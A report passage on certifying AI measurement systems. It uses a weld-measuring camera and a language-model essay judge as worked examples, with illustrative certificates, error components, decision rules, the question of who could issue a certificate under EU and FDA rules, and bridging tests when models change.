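In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit for approval, including repeatability and reproducibility studies as part of the evidence on performance. Such studies were already familiar in the FDA's field. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, doesn't bind makers.

For an eye-screening system such as LumineticsCore, a repeatability study would mean photographing each patient again with the same camera and operator. A reproducibility study would add other operators, cameras and clinics. The sample would need enough patients near the referral threshold, since almost any system would look consistent on obviously healthy eyes.

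### The contents of a certificate

A certificate has to fill the gaps in these documents. Because the robustness draft leaves the conditions to the vendor, the certificate has to state them. It also has to distinguish the conditions in which the system may operate from those the tester varied. A certificate that permits use at any hour means less if every test took place at night. A separate entry has to describe the sample, including who chose it and how many cases were near a limit.

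A certificate should report each component of measurement error separately, with an interval, so that readers can see when a good result from a small study may be luck. For bias, it should give both the average difference from the reference and the typical difference on a single case. The word-counting essay judge described earlier had zero bias because its marks averaged 3.5, the same as the panel's, but its marks typically differed from the panel's by 2.1 marks out of 6.

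The two sample certificates below use invented results. The weld study is the 180-photograph study suggested earlier, with results corrected for the average effects of light and angle. The essay study has 1,800 runs, and its exam has a pass mark of 60. All intervals are 90% intervals.

| Entry | Weld station | Essay judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity judged | Length of the weld in mm | Mark out of 100 under the 2027 marking scheme |
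| Version | Station 3, model 4.2, its own lamp, lens and clamp | One dated model, one prompt, temperature 1, average of nine runs in new sessions |
| Range of conditions | 400 to 900 lux, tilt up to 5 degrees, dull or shiny steel | Typed English essays of 300 to 900 words, any time of day |
| Factors varied | Three light levels and three angles, two photographs of each combination | Six wordings of the prompt, three runs of each, spread over a week |
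| Sample | 10 welds from 10 days, chosen by the laboratory | 100 essays chosen by the laboratory, 40 of them within 6 marks of the pass mark |
| Error components (standard deviations) | Lighting 0.20 mm (0.16 to 0.28), viewpoint 0.20 mm (0.16 to 0.28), repeats 0.10 mm (0.09 to 0.11) | Single runs 3.0 marks (2.9 to 3.1), wording 2.0 marks (1.8 to 2.2) |
| Total error in use | 0.30 mm (0.26 to 0.38) | 2.2 marks (2.1 to 2.4) |
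| Average difference from reference | +0.05 mm (−0.04 to +0.14), from 30 welds on a coordinate measuring machine | +0.4 marks (−0.1 to +0.9), from 100 essays with five examiners each |
| Typical difference on one case | 0.30 mm | 3.2 marks, including the panel's own error |
| Decision rule | Accept from 34.7 to 45.3 mm, reject below 33.3 or above 46.7 mm, otherwise measure by hand | Pass at 65 or more, fail below 55, otherwise send to an examiner |
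| Events that void it | New model, lamp, lens or clamp, or control welds that read 0.3 mm off on average | New model, prompt or marking scheme, or control essays whose average moves by 0.5 marks |

Neither specimen certificate includes a gauge ratio or an ICC, because these statistics depend on how varied the sample is. A reader who knows the error in millimetres or marks can calculate the ratio for their own welds or pupils.

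The essay certificate includes the wording of the prompt as a source of error, even though the board will use only one wording. Another equally sensible wording would have given some pupils a different mark, and the pupils had no say in the choice. Differences between models are left out of the total error because the certificate covers a single dated version of one model. The laboratory should still run a second model and report the difference, so that the board knows how much the marks depend on its choice of vendor.

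The decision rules follow from the errors. For the welds, the upper limit of 45.3 mm comes from the earlier expanded uncertainty of 0.70 mm. If the true error is at the top of its interval, 0.38 mm, the expanded uncertainty is 0.84 mm, and a cautious certifier would lower the limit to about 45.2 mm. For the essays, twice the total error is 4.5 marks, which the board rounds up to 5. If pupils average 65 with a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the essays would go to an examiner. A board that can't afford this should look for a better judge or test several wordings together rather than narrow the band, since even unlimited runs wouldn't remove the 2.0 marks of error from the wording.

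The essay certificate would be stronger if it reported separate results for long essays, short essays and second-language writers, but a hundred essays are too few for that. With 20 essays in a group, the interval for the group's average difference would extend more than a mark either side, so the test could miss a bias that mattered to pupils near the limit.

### Who could issue it

In the simplest case, the one VDI wrote its guideline for, the buyer and supplier test the system together on delivery. The result is a contract document and doesn't need an outside body. But a pupil or patient is not a party to that contract and has more reason to want an independent tester.

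EU law already provides for independent testers, which it calls notified bodies. The EU's 2026 regulation adds a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes cover three kinds of biometric system, such as remote identification, and AI in products that have their own safety laws. Others describe the technology, including image processing and generative AI. A body with the right codes could assess an AI system that reads medical scans. No code covers exam marking, because the AI Act lets providers assess those systems themselves.

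A management-system certificate covers a vendor's procedures, so it can't substitute for a certificate covering the AI system itself. ISO/IEC 42006, which Portail Qualité lists as published, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, so a buyer can check whether an auditor is qualified to inspect those procedures. For AI systems themselves, the list includes a 2024 European technical report on conformity assessment. But ISO/IEC 42007, on designing conformity assessment schemes, and prEN 18285, a European framework for conformity assessment, were still under development in July 2026.

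Testing laboratories seem best placed to make the measurements. Many are already accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and have the instruments to measure welds independently. A laboratory that tests essay marking would also need examiners and essays, so it would probably have to work with an exam regulator. The examiners would cost far more than the computing. At £10 per marking, having five examiners mark each of 100 essays would cost £5,000, while Messing's 50,760 language-model verdicts cost about $12.

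The laboratory should choose the test essays and keep them secret, because a vendor that knew them could tune the judge to them. They are hard to keep secret when the judge runs on the vendor's servers, since every test sends the vendor the essays. The laboratory could mix the test essays with ordinary work from schools, forbid the vendor by contract to store them, and replace some each year.

### When the model changes

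Vendors may put off useful repairs if every change voids a certificate, but a certificate that no change can void will soon describe a system that no longer exists. The robustness draft is stronger on changes than on repeats. It requires regular checks against the original thresholds, using new data from actual use, at a frequency that depends on the risk. If a network keeps learning, testers must assess each update on both the old data and the new. This would reveal, for example, whether a camera had lost the ability to judge dull welds after learning to judge shiny ones.

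The draft also covers changes that leave the model alone. When a vendor moves a network to different hardware or software, ISO/IEC recommends a statistical check that the system still meets its thresholds. The check has to account for changes in the order of calculations, which can alter a language model's answer, as the experiments with temperature zero showed.

Regulators have tried to separate planned changes from unplanned ones. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA allows something similar through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the intended changes, the tests for each one and the effect on risk. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry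 out those changes without a new application.

A certificate could work the same way, with a short "bridging" test for planned updates. For the essay judge, the laboratory would have the new version mark the same 100 essays nine times each and compare each essay's average with its old one. Run-to-run error gives each average a standard deviation of 1 mark. If nothing has changed, the differences between versions should therefore have a standard deviation of about √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 marks, and the average of the 100 differences should be within about 0.3 marks of zero.

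Suppose the overall average hasn't changed, but the differences between the two versions' marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 3, and so a variance of 9. Variation between runs accounts for 2 of that 9. The remaining 7 is real disagreement between the versions about particular essays, with a standard deviation of √7, or about 2.6 marks. The new version would therefore change many results near the pass mark, and the laboratory would have to compare it with the panel again. The examiners' existing marks remain valid as long as the marking scheme does, so they would only need to mark any essays the laboratory has replaced.

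The AI Act's transition rules give some vendors a reason to avoid updates, or to describe them as minor. A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's requirements begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A private exam company that bought its AI judge in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years by keeping the old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

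If an exam board's AI judge changes halfway through the marking, two pupils who sat the same exam may face different standards. The board should therefore use one version for the whole exam session and test any replacement before the next. It also needs a backup in case the vendor withdraws that version early, such as a second certified judge that has already marked the same control essays, or enough examiners to finish the work.
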